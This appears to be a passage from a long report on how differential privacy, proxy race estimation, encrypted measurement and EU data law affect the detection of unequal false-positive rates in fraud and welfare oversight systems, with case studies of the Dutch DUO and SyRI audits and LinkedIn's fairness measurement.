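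The same thing happened when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to recognise gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned people. In a test on tweets, where 1,000 of the 61,000 examples were in African-American English, it reduced accuracy far more for those tweets than for tweets in standard American English. Accuracy tended to fall most for groups on which the non-private model was already less accurate.

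These experiments measured accuracy in image and text tasks, so they don't predict how many honest customers a private fraud model would wrongly flag. But a fraud model also learns about atypical people from few, often unusual records, so the same mechanism probably applies.

Watson gives an invented example closer to oversight, in which a model predicts reoffending for 5,000 white and 500 Black defendants. Private training with ε = 1 raises the false positive rate from 12% to 18% for the white defendants and from 15% to 28% for the Black defendants. Watson also reproduces less alarming measured results from an experiment by Pannekoek and Spigler on census data. A private neural network with ε = 0.1 was 84.0% accurate, compared with 84.1% for an ordinary one, and the gap between groups in favourable predictions was 13.6 points, compared with 13.1. Adding a fairness constraint to the private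 network reduced the gap to 4.8 points and accuracy to 83.0%.

Some common ways to reduce errors for small groups do not work with private training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that developers can't copy a small group's records or give them extra weight, as Amsterdam did with its welfare cases, because clipping then no longer limits each person's influence in the way the guarantee assumes. Developers could give the group a weaker guarantee, and Watson mentions ε = 2 for a minority and 0.5 for the majority. One person's record could then make a result up to 7.4 times as likely in the minority, but only 1.6 times in the majority. This would correct the group's errors by taking away some of its privacy, which was the original problem.

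### Does better tuning remove the effect?

Before training, developers choose settings such as the batch size, the size of each correction and the clipping limit. Earlier studies of private training had reused settings that worked well for ordinary training. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) concluded that private training does not necessarily harm fairness when developers choose a model's design to suit it.

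Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* on six datasets, with ε = 5. They trained ordinary models, private models with the same settings, and private models with settings chosen for accuracy under private training. Of their several fairness measures, the most relevant to wrong flags is the gap between two groups in false positives or false negatives, whichever is larger. That measure does not apply to one dataset, which contains handwritten digits.

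| Prediction and groups compared | Did private training significantly widen the gap in errors? | Did tuning help? |
|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | Yes | Yes, it removed the effect |
| Passing the bar exam, men and women | No | No significant change |
| Rearrest, men and women | No | No significant change |
| Employment, people with and without difficulty seeing | Yes | No |
| Gender from photographs, people with and without glasses | Yes | No |

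Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets, so it is worth doing. But it did not reliably protect the smaller group, and it improved none of the fairness measures for people with difficulty seeing. The results also changed when Demelius and colleagues chose the settings by AUC instead of accuracy. Private training then widened the gap in errors on the rearrest data and no longer did so on the income data. Developers therefore have to check the error that matters on their own data.

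Tuning also reduces privacy, because a developer who trains hundreds of private models on the same records and keeps the best one releases more information than the final model's ε accounts for. Demelius and colleagues cite evidence that this extra leakage is small in practice, but methods for measuring it properly are still immature.

One variant of private training shrinks all gradients by the same proportion, so that long ones keep their relative size. In tests, it often helped and rarely did harm, but it did not reliably narrow the gaps.

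### More records, and noise that levels down

Mangold and colleagues proved that the fairness cost of privacy shrinks as the data grow. The difference between a private model's gap in errors and that of the best ordinary model is at most roughly proportional to

√p ÷ n,

where p is the number of internal numbers in the model and n is the number of training records. Ten times as many records make the limit ten times smaller, and a model with a hundred times as many internal numbers makes it ten times larger. Since n counts everybody's records, majority records help as well. The proof covers simple models whose training has a single best solution, such as some kinds of logistic regression, and not neural networks. It also only ensures that the private model is nearly as fair as the ordinary one, which may itself be unfair.

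The limit is higher for a group with many members close to the threshold, because small changes to the model then reverse more decisions. In the worked example, if privacy noise moved the threshold from 2 to 1.9, the false positive rate would rise from 2.3% to 2.9% for the majority and from 9.1% to 10.3% for the atypical group, about twice as large an increase in percentage points.

Noise can also narrow a gap. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, studied noise that an operator adds to the recorded features. They measured how easily a classifier can separate two types of people, such as honest and fraudulent, within each group. If a feature follows a bell curve for each type, the measure is

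(distance between the two averages)² ÷ (8 × (spread² + variance of the noise)).

A higher value means the best possible classifier makes fewer errors. They found that the effect of noise on the gap between two groups depends on the data. The table shows the formula's results for two of their examples, with a noise variance of 1.

| Example | First group, without noise → with noise | Second group, without noise → with noise | Gap |
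|---|---|---|---|
| Noise hurts fairness | 5.8 → 4.9 | 4.5 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 3.9 |
| Noise helps fairness | 0.42 → 0.38 | 11.5 → 0.68 | 11.1 → 0.3 |

In both examples the second group has the narrower spread, so the same noise harms it more. In the first example it goes from slightly worse off to much worse off. In the second it starts far better off and loses nearly all its advantage, while the first group gains nothing. Nichani and colleagues found that noise sometimes gave a smaller gap for the same overall accuracy, but noise in the features can't make the best possible classifier more accurate for anyone.

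An oversight system that narrows the gap between groups' false positive rates by adding noise may do more harm. Suppose an operator in the worked example added noise with a variance of 1 to everyone's score and kept the threshold at 2. The atypical group's false positive rate would be 1.7 times the majority's instead of four times. But the system would flag about 7,400 honest majority people instead of 2,140, and about 660 honest atypical people instead of 451.

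### Official statistics on small populations

Governments publish counts of small groups and use them to share out money and services. *The Unintended Effects of Privacy in Decision and Learning* (Fioretto, 2024) notes that US census counts help divide $665 billion among 132 economic security programmes. The same tables can expose people. *Equity and Privacy* (Pujol and Machanavajjhala, 2021) reports that the Census Bureau reconstructed the exact age, race and census block of almost half the population by combining its published 2010 statistics.

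Privacy noise prevents that kind of reconstruction, but the same amount of noise affects a small count far more than a large one. Suppose a county prints ballots in a language if at least 100 people there speak it, and the published count has noise with ε = 1. A community of 101 speakers would fall below the threshold about 18% of the time, while one of 10,000 practically never would. When Pujol and Machanavajjhala simulated decisions about voting materials, they found that minority languages were more often near the threshold, so their speakers were more likely to lose the materials wrongly.

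The errors don't always hurt the smaller party. In a simulation of school funding with very strong privacy protection, small districts received up to ten times their proper share and large ones lost up to half of theirs. The distortion was smaller at the levels of privacy that agencies actually use.

The agency can allow for the noise because it knows how much it added. Pujol and Machanavajjhala suggest slightly increasing the total budget for schools, so that no district is likely to receive less than it would have without the noise. Similarly, when a noisy count is near a threshold, an oversight body could treat it as uncertain and decide in the group's favour.

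No correction works for the smallest groups. Holikachuk, a native Alaskan language, has five known speakers, so any method that hides whether a particular person speaks it must also hide most of the information about whether anyone in the area does.

### Adding noise before collection

In all these examples, a trusted organisation holds the true records and adds noise only to what it releases. With local differential privacy, people add the noise themselves, so the collector never receives the true answer. The simplest method is randomised response. A person asked a yes-or-no question gives the true answer with probability

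e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

and the false answer otherwise, as Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) set out in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*. At ε = 1, the answer is true 73% of the time.

Suppose the 99,000 honest people in the worked example all state their group in this way. About 3,620 of the 4,950 atypical people give their true label, and about 25,290 of the 94,050 majority people give the atypical label instead of their own. Only one in eight of the roughly 28,900 people labelled atypical then belongs to the group, so someone who saw a leaked label would learn little about the person it describes.

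The noisy labels also hide the unfairness. The false positive rate is 3.1% among people labelled atypical and 2.4% among the rest, a gap of 0.7 points, although the true gap is still 6.8 points. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh treat a weaker link between labels and outcomes as an advantage in training data, because the model then learns less discrimination. In an audit, however, reading the noisy rates as the real ones would be a serious mistake.

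An auditor who knows how often the labels are false can correct for this. Suppose investigators have established that 2,591 of the flagged people were honest. If none of them were atypical, 26.9% would still carry the atypical label by chance, or about 697 people. The actual number is about 905.5 on average, and each atypical person adds 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 to the expected count. The corrected number of atypical people wrongly flagged is therefore

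(905.5 − 697) ÷ 0.462 ≈ 451,

which is the true figure.

The estimate depends on the random labels, and its standard error (the typical size of the mistake) is about 49. In 95% of cases, it would fall between about 350 and 550. If official statistics supply the size of the group, this range is precise enough to show that something is wrong, because it corresponds to a false positive rate between 7% and 11%, at least three times the majority's.

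In a town of 1,000 people with 50 atypical members, differential privacy doesn't remove the conflict. The system would wrongly flag about 4.5 honest atypical people, but the standard error of that estimate would be about 4.9. The auditor couldn't tell whether the group was treated far worse than the majority or never wrongly flagged at all. Setting ε to 3 would cut the error to about 1.2, but it would also weaken privacy, because about half of the people labelled atypical would then really belong to the group.

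If a trusted body held the true labels and added noise only to the published count, the error would be about 1.4 at ε = 1, for both the town and the whole population. For the whole population, a method that doesn't require trusting the collector has an error about 35 times as large.

People should also randomise their answer only once. If they randomised it again every year, the majority of five answers would match the true label 88% of the time.

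### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy doesn't prevent conclusions about a group. In Watson's example, a survey shows that 99 of 100 people in a postcode smoke, so any resident probably smokes. Jagielski and colleagues say that a fair model should reveal nothing about a person's race beyond what others could have inferred if that person had declined to state it. Those inferences can still do harm. If a bank learns, with full differential privacy, that customers who send money to a certain country are more often fraudsters, it may check all such customers more often, including those who refused to give data.

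Adding privacy noise to the block counts that the Census Bureau gave the Army would not have protected Japanese Americans. At ε = 1, the count for a block with 40 Japanese American residents would have been about 39 or 41, and the Army would still have known which blocks to go to.

Differential privacy also leaves the original records exposed when an organisation adds noise only to its results. The records stay in its database, where an employee, a thief or a government with a court order can still read them. NIST warns that software vendors may say differential privacy makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database, and it published guidelines in 2025 to help buyers evaluate such claims.

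Adding noise before collection closes much of this gap for the group label. An official who seized the randomised labels in the worked example would get a list of about 28,900 honest people, of whom 3,620 were atypical, and would miss another 1,330 atypical people. The list would still help a little, because people on it are two and a half times as likely as average to belong to the group. Surnames, postcodes and transfers abroad in the same file would reveal more, since randomising the label does not hide them.

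## Can unequal error rates be measured without storing group labels?

Randomised labels let an auditor estimate a gap in false positives, but the operator still holds a noisy label for every person. An auditor can often measure the gap using labels for a sample of people, kept only until the counting is done. A system that uses labels in its decisions, for instance to set a separate threshold for each group, needs a label for everyone it scores, for as long as it runs.

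In the worked example, the system wrongly flags about 2,591 honest people, of whom 451 (17.4%) are atypical. Suppose a watchdog knows from official statistics that the group makes up 5% of honest customers. It could pick 300 of the wrongly flagged people at random, ask each which group they belong to, and delete the answers after counting them. About 52 would be atypical. Allowing for chance, the share would usually fall between 13% and 22%, well above 5%. The ratio of the two groups' false positive rates is then

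(17.4% ÷ 5%) ÷ (82.6% ÷ 95%) ≈ 4.

This way, 300 people give a label once, instead of 100,000 people having one stored permanently. Fixing the unequal error rates may require no labels, for instance if the bank starts asking for an explanation before it freezes an account.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the group makes up 5% of honest customers. If the true share is 10%, the same sample implies a ratio of only 1.9. The estimate also fails if atypical people refuse to answer more often than others, and the watchdog has to know which flagged people were honest.

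### Why organisations often have no labels

In January 2021 President Biden ordered US federal agencies to assess whether their programmes treated racial and other groups unequally. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined the plans that 25 agencies filed in response, and 21 of those agencies named missing demographic data as an obstacle.

Two laws explain much of this. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets an agency collect personal data only if it is relevant and necessary to the agency's purpose, and generally bars the agency from sharing the data with another agency without the person's written consent. The exceptions include statistical research, but none explicitly covers checking for bias. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, an agency that wants to add a question to a form usually needs approval from the White House budget office and must invite public comment.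 That process delayed a pilot to ask Medicare enrollees about race. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, and Treasury officials said that confidentiality laws prevented the IRS from getting the information from the Census Bureau.

Collecting less data did not always protect people. Into the early 2020s, when applicants for food aid left the race question blank, officials recorded a guess based on their appearance, and these guesses were less reliable than the applicants' own answers would have been.

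Privacy was also sometimes a convenient reason not to collect data. Gupta and colleagues documented cases in which agencies or companies resisted collecting data because it might reveal bias and lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related areas. Some had no access to personal data, while the law required others to collect demographic data. Many lacked the data they thought they needed to detect bias. They also had doubts about how to define the categories, how to get meaningful consent, and whether a private company should guess anyone's ethnicity.

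President Trump ended the federal effort on January 20, 2025, when he revoked Biden's order and told agencies to end their equity plans. Two months later he ordered them to share records with one another more freely to find waste and fraud. Agencies could therefore combine records more easily to look for suspects, but they no longer had orders to check whom they wrongly suspected.

### Guessing race from a name and address

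If nobody has asked people for their group, an auditor can estimate it. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census tables of surnames and neighbourhoods. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ (the same product, added up over all groups).

Suppose there are two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname belong to the minority. A person with that surname lives in a postcode that is home to 2% of the whole minority and 0.5% of the whole majority. Multiplying the surname and postcode figures gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for the minority and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003 for the majority, so the probability that the person belongs to the minority is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.003), or 73%.

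An auditor can count a person as, for example, 0.73 of a minority member and 0.27 of a majority member instead of assigning them to one group. The minority's false positive rate is then the sum of the minority fractions over the honest people flagged, divided by the sum of those fractions over all honest people.

Inferring group membership from surnames and postcodes requires only census tables and the names and addresses that the operator already has, but it leaves the operator with a guess about every person's group. It does not work for disability or irregular earnings, because surnames and postcodes reveal little about them.

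Lenders may not ask about race in most American lending, so regulators have relied on guesses about borrowers' race, most prominently in the CFPB's 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans. Insurance rules in Colorado and New York now anticipate the use of such guesses too. They can detect a very large gap, as in 2023, when Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used names and addresses to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

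Smaller gaps are harder to measure this way. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, proved that when an auditor treats guessed groups as the real ones, each group's estimated outcome is a weighted mixture of the true groups' outcomes. This tends to pull the minority's figure toward the majority's, even if most of the guesses are correct.

In the worked example, suppose the guesses identify 80% of honest atypical people and mistake 2% of the honest majority for atypical. The guesses are right for 97% of people, but the atypical label covers 3,960 atypical people and 1,881 majority members. If guessing errors are unrelated to flags, the measured false positive rates are 6.9% for people labelled atypical and 2.3% for people labelled majority. The measured gap is 4.6 points, about a third smaller than the true gap of 6.8 points.

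Errors in guessing people's group are often related to whether the system flags them. An atypical person with a common majority surname in a mostly majority suburb may also have more conventional finances. Suppose the system flags only 3% of the atypical people wrongly guessed to be in the majority, and 9% of the majority members wrongly guessed to be atypical, perhaps because they live in the same poor neighbourhoods as atypical people. The measured gap is then 8.0 points, larger than the real one.

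Xin and colleagues found both effects in data from North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. They linked these records to car-insurance premiums by postcode. The errors in the guesses varied with the racial mix and wealth of each area, and remained correlated with premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors. Depending on the comparison, disparities looked smaller or larger with guessed race than with the race voters reported. An auditor can correct for the error in randomised labels because the auditor chose its size, but nobody knows the error rates of the guesses for a particular bank's customers.

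### LinkedIn's encrypted measurement

LinkedIn tests whether its ranking systems serve racial groups equally, although only about 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which combines these answers with BISG guesses. A testing team prepares the race estimates, and a separate product team holds the results to be tested, such as a 1 for each member whom a model wrongly flagged and a 0 for everyone else.

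The testing team first randomises the survey answers. Each stays true with a probability of 94.7%, which corresponds to ε = 4.5, a weak guarantee by itself. It also slightly lowers any probability above 0.825, so that survey answers don't stand out from the guesses. Then the measurement begins:

1. The testing team scrambles the members' identifiers with a secret key, encrypts the race estimates, sends both to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
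2. The product team scrambles the identifiers again with its own key, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team scrambles the identifiers in its own table, encrypts the results and sends that table too.
4. The testing team adds its own scrambling to those identifiers. The order of the two keys makes no difference, so each member now has the same code in both tables. The team matches the rows and deletes the codes.
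5. The testing team decrypts the race estimates, which no longer have identifiers attached, and uses them as weights to add up the encrypted results.
6. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get each group's average.

Step 5 uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. The testing team also multiplies each group's two totals by the same random number. This number cancels out in the division, so the product team learns the group's average but not its size.

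Neither team sees a member's identity, race estimate and result together. Both teams keep their keys only in working memory and destroy them after each session, so a thief or official who later took the stored files would not find a table of members' races. That person could still estimate the races again from the names and addresses in the files.

The two teams also work for the same company. If the testing team secretly kept its original table, it could probably match many rows to members, because a set of six precise probabilities is often distinctive. It would learn who was in the test, but not their results. Giving one of the two roles to an outside body would provide stronger protection. Airbnb and Meta both involve outside parties in their measurements of racial disparities.

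On artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003, so the main risk to accuracy comes from the guesses rather than the encryption. If many members have surnames and addresses that reveal little, they count almost equally toward every group, and the measured gaps shrink toward zero. The census tables behind the guesses also date from 2010 and have no category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, a category the US government added to its standard in 2024.

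LinkedIn has reported tests of two ranking systems and found no significant racial differences in either. But the company reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals (the ranges that probably contain the true values) don't all overlap. Small groups have wide intervals, so this criterion can easily miss disparities that affect them. For one test, LinkedIn merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group, because the test needed enough neighbouring pairs from each group in the rankings. It also left out residents of some states because of those states' privacy laws.

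Osoba and colleagues warn that testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing an ordinary system would have. A small welfare agency would probably do better to find a trusted body that already holds the labels.

### The Dutch student-finance audit

The best example of such an arrangement comes from the Netherlands, where students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency, DUO, used a rule that gave each student 0 to 180 points based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. An 18-year-old in vocational training who lived around the corner from their parents scored higher than a 22-year-old at a university across the country. Staff used the scores to choose whom to investigate, then sent inspectors to those students' homes to check their addresses.

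The rule did not use ethnicity, and DUO did not record it. But in June 2023 journalists reported that more than 95% of the students who appealed against DUO's decisions had a migration background. The education minister commissioned the accounting firm PwC to investigate, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a nonprofit that tests algorithms. PwC had only postcode-level statistics on migration and could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated similar students alike.

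Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, already had records of where residents and their parents were born. According to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, DUO sent the office each student's citizen number, the three facts used in the score, and the outcome of each step, from the risk category to any appeal. The office matched these to its own records and returned only counts, so DUO never learned any student's origin. The counts covered more than 300,000 students. The office rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.

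Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports the results. In 2014, 22% of the 248,650 grant recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent were born outside Europe. The table compares this group with students of Dutch origin.

| Step in 2014 | Times as likely for students with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| The rule rated the student high-risk | 2.0 |
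| Staff selected the student for a check | 6.2 |
| Staff selected the student, among those rated high-risk | 5.5 |
| Staff selected the student, among those rated low-risk | 1.8 |
| Inspectors visited and found no misuse | 3.0 |

The last row is the closest to a ratio of false positive rates. Most of the disparity arose after the software had finished scoring, so an audit of the scoring rule alone would have missed it. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but said the working instructions may have been responsible. The instructions excluded student residences from home visits, for example, and treated living with relatives as a reason to visit.

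Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be selected but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing, which suggests that inspectors more often concluded that these students had cheated. These students may have broken the rules more often, or DUO may have accepted weak evidence against them. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that a few conversations with neighbours could be enough for a student to lose the grant, and that DUO lost one in four of the court cases students brought. DUO also checked some students at random, but that sample was too small to show which explanation was right.

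The government had apologised in March 2024, before the figures arrived. After they arrived, the minister acknowledged that the bias was worse than previously thought. In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, and in November the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that DUO had chosen its criteria from "experience and common sense" without objective justification.

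In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination advised the government to stop profiling people and to check either a random sample or everyone, according to *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (Advalvas, 2026). DUO is building a new system anyway, and the minister has promised an independent review before the system starts.

The audit exposed little new information, because the Dutch state already had a register of where people and their parents were born. But that register would be dangerous under a hostile government, and countries without one can't easily copy the method. The audit also counted the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch, so it could not reveal any bias against them. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* concluded that the checks also discriminated by social and economic status, which a comparison by birthplace cannot measure.

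### Searching for a gap without any labels

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without the statistics office. Their software repeatedly splits the population into clusters of similar people to find ones that the system flags unusually often. It then checks the differences on a fifth of the data, set aside beforehand, to avoid reporting patterns that arose by chance.

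The software divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. The rule had rated 3% of the first cluster as high-risk, 19% of the second and 50% of the third. The third contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. By comparing the clusters with the statistics office's tables, the researchers estimated that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in each cluster, respectively, had a non-European background.

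The software was given only the three facts in DUO's rule, so its results largely reproduced the rule. The tables showed that the rule affected migrants' children more than others. The method also compared how often students were rated high-risk, not how often the rating was wrong, because DUO had checked outcomes for only 3,179 students. A watchdog without group labels can still use the method to decide where to investigate, and it needs no new personal data.

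### What an audit should disclose

An auditor with partial labels can easily publish a misleading number. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used American census survey data to simulate audits that compared five ways of training a model and recommended one. Hiding some of the race and sex labels from the training methods changed the audit's recommendation in 37% of comparisons. That figure is misleading on its own, because rerunning the audit with every label present and a new random selection of data changed the recommendation in 54%.

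Tomar therefore proposes that an audit publish each rate next to a baseline showing how much it varies when nothing important has changed. The audit should also list the methods it compared and report combined groups, such as women of one ethnicity, because a correction can narrow the gap between men and women while making some of these groups worse off. One method in the simulation met its fairness target by lowering overall accuracy by 13.3 points, and accuracy for the worst-served group fell by the same amount.

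Tomar's simulation hid group labels only from the methods that trained or corrected the models. Tomar used the true labels to measure the results, which a real auditor with missing labels can't do. An audit of an oversight system should also state how many people had labels, where those labels came from, how many people refused to give one, and which groups were too small to report.

### How small can a group be?

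Suppose an auditor has correct group labels and knows who was honest. With records of about 100 honest members of a group, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting that the group's false positive rate is 9.1% when the majority's is 2.3%. If the group's rate is only 1.5 times the majority's, the same chance of detection requires about 1,500 records.

Tomar's audits drop any group with fewer than 25 records. Among 25 honest atypical people in the worked example, the expected number of wrong flags is 2.3, and there is a 9% chance of none. A rate calculated from 25 records therefore can't rule out a serious problem.

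Privacy rules raise the minimum number of people an audit needs. If a statistics office withholds counts below ten, as the Dutch one did, an auditor would normally need about 110 honest atypical people to see how many were wrongly flagged. It would need about 440 if the system treated the group as well as the majority, so small groups would find it hardest to show that a system was fair to them. Removing the limit would expose people, because if one table covers eleven people and another covers ten of them, subtracting one from the other reveals the eleventh person's result. LinkedIn sets minimum group sizes partly to prevent this, since encrypting the calculation does not hide what the published totals reveal.

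Guesses from names stop working sooner. Suppose a group has 100 members among 100,000 honest people, and the guesses find 80 of them but also mislabel 0.5% of everyone else as members. Only 80 of the roughly 580 people labelled as members would be in the group, so a true gap of 6.8 percentage points in error rates would look like about 1 point.

An auditor can combine several years of records if the system did not change during that time. If the combined records still cover only 50 people, the system in the example would wrongly flag four or five of them. A watchdog would learn more by reading those few case files, with the people's consent, than by calculating a rate.

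## What does the law allow an overseer to collect?

A bank that asks 300 wrongly flagged customers about their ethnicity needs a legal ground for doing so, even if it deletes the answers within a week. US law regulates such questions sector by sector. For example, it bars lenders from asking most borrowers about race. The European Union has a general law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and most public bodies since 2018.

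### Enough data, but no more

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose an organisation holds them for. The word "adequate" means the organisation must hold enough data for that purpose, although people usually read the principle as an upper limit. An agency that judged people's fortnightly earnings from a yearly total, as Australia's did, would struggle to show in Europe that its data were adequate.

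Under minimisation, an overseer can therefore ask for more data, but it must be able to explain why it needs each fact about each person. A bank can easily justify asking a flagged customer why they send money abroad, because the answer may allow it to release the account. Asking every customer would be much harder to justify.

Stricter rules apply to special category data. These are data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify someone. An organisation may not use them unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but people must give it freely, and it is doubtful that customers can do so when the bank asking has just frozen their account. Another is substantial public interest, if a law sets out the purpose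 and the safeguards.

The list doesn't closely match the dangers. It covers disability, as health data, but not nationality, sex, age, income or language. A record of nationality may be more dangerous to an undocumented migrant than a record of religion, yet an organisation can hold it under the ordinary rules. Those rules still give people some protection. The Dutch data protection authority applied them when it found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful.

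Ordinary records can also become special category data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the name of someone's partner counts if it indirectly reveals their sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a bank that guesses customers' ethnicity from their surnames is probably handling special category data, so guessing would not avoid the ban.

When a government agency collects the data, it must also respect the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The agency needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a pressing social need. The intrusion must be proportionate to the aim, and there must be no less intrusive method reasonably available.

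### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), applied these tests to a Dutch system that linked government records to find fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Cities, the tax authority, the immigration service and other bodies could jointly ask for a SyRI project, which worked as follows:

1. The agencies sent their files to a foundation, which replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
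2. The foundation's software checked the coded files against a risk model. Each risk indicator earned points, and anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a potential hit.
3. The foundation restored the identities of the potential hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which ones deserved a risk report.
4. The report stayed in a register for up to two years. Nobody had to tell the person about it.

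The government told the court that an indicator earned more points the less likely it was to occur. Such a rule disadvantages people with unusual but honest lives. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including tax, debts, housing, education, pensions and whether someone had to take a civic integration course, a requirement that strongly suggests they are a migrant. The government had used SyRI only in districts it regarded as problem areas.

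The court agreed with the government that fraud was serious enough to create a pressing need, citing uncontested estimates that included €153 million a year in social security fraud. It did not require the government to prove in advance that SyRI worked, although the campaigners who had sued argued that the projects had produced no results.

The court found the law disproportionate. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so people could not defend themselves against a report, and the court could not check how the model worked. The judges saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on low income or an immigrant background. Analysts looked for false positives, but how they chose cases was also secret, so the judges could not tell whether this removed any bias.

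On data minimisation, the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible" for SyRI. Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body assessed the combined data before a project began. The court declared the SyRI rules not binding but left in place a broader rule that lets the agencies exchange data to fight fraud.

The SyRI ruling comes from a court of first instance and rests on several missing safeguards taken together. It doesn't limit how many facts an agency may use. The court said risk profiles can be lawful, and it distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which agencies exchanged a limited set of data and based their profiles on objective criteria. But SyRI already replaced names with codes, and the foundation destroyed its files within four weeks of passing on the hits. An agency that adds data to reduce wrong flags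 should therefore not expect coding and quick deletion to be enough. It would also need to disclose what it looks for and have someone independent assess the combined data first.

### An exception for finding bias

The ban on special category data also makes unequal errors harder to find, and none of the GDPR's exceptions mentions testing for bias. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act partly addressed this by allowing providers of high-risk AI systems to use special category data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name.

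High-risk systems include those that score people's creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits, but the Act exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank that had built its own software could therefore test its loan model under Article 10(5), but not its payment-fraud checks. Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, had no such permission even for high-risk systems.

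The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may use special category data only as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions:

- **(a)** Other data would not do the job, including anonymised data and synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones).
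- **(b)** Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider applies the best current security and privacy methods, including replacing names with codes.
- **(c)** Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
- **(d)** No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- **(e)** The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
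- **(f)** The provider keeps a written record of why it needed these data and why other data would not have worked.

Condition (a) favours the methods that expose people least. If a statistics office can supply counts by group, as one did for the Dutch student-finance agency, an agency could hardly claim that it needs to hold the labels itself. The case for accurate labels is stronger in a town with 50 atypical people, where noise added to protect privacy would hide the answer.

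Condition (d) should stop a company from passing customers' ethnicity to advertisers or data brokers, but it can also make a model harder to correct. Suppose a bank uses a model it bought. The bank can ask its customers for labels, but only the vendor can retrain the model, and the bank is not allowed to send the vendor the labelled records. It could send error rates for each group instead, which would reveal the problem but give the vendor little to train on. It is unclear whether a contractor working on the bank's instructions counts as another party.

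Paragraph 2 of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply. The suspected bias must be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The paragraph specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, for example when a bank's fraud flags become next year's training data.

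Paragraph 2 does not require anyone to look for bias. Another article requires providers of high-risk systems to do so, but the AI Act does not require it of a bank for its payment checks. An organisation that would rather not know its error rates can leave the permission unused, much as some American agencies and companies avoided collecting data that might reveal bias.

### Which extra data does Article 4a cover?

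Article 4a is narrower than it may look, because only one of the four kinds of data that reduce unequal errors fits it well.

| Extra data | Does Article 4a help? | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| More records of the group | Only with any special category data in them, and only to detect or correct bias | Data minimisation and an ordinary legal ground |
| A group label | Yes, for labels such as ethnicity, religion or disability | Nationality, sex and age usually need no exception, but the ordinary rules apply |
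| More features per person | Hardly ever | Data minimisation, plus an exception such as consent if a feature reveals health or religion |
| Independently checked outcomes | No | For an agency, a legal basis and the proportionality test |

Even for group labels, the permission suits some corrections better than others. A developer could delete the labels after a reweighting like Amsterdam's. Separate thresholds for each group are hard to reconcile with condition (e), because the system needs the labels for as long as it runs. Applying a different threshold to someone because of their ethnicity may also be illegal discrimination.

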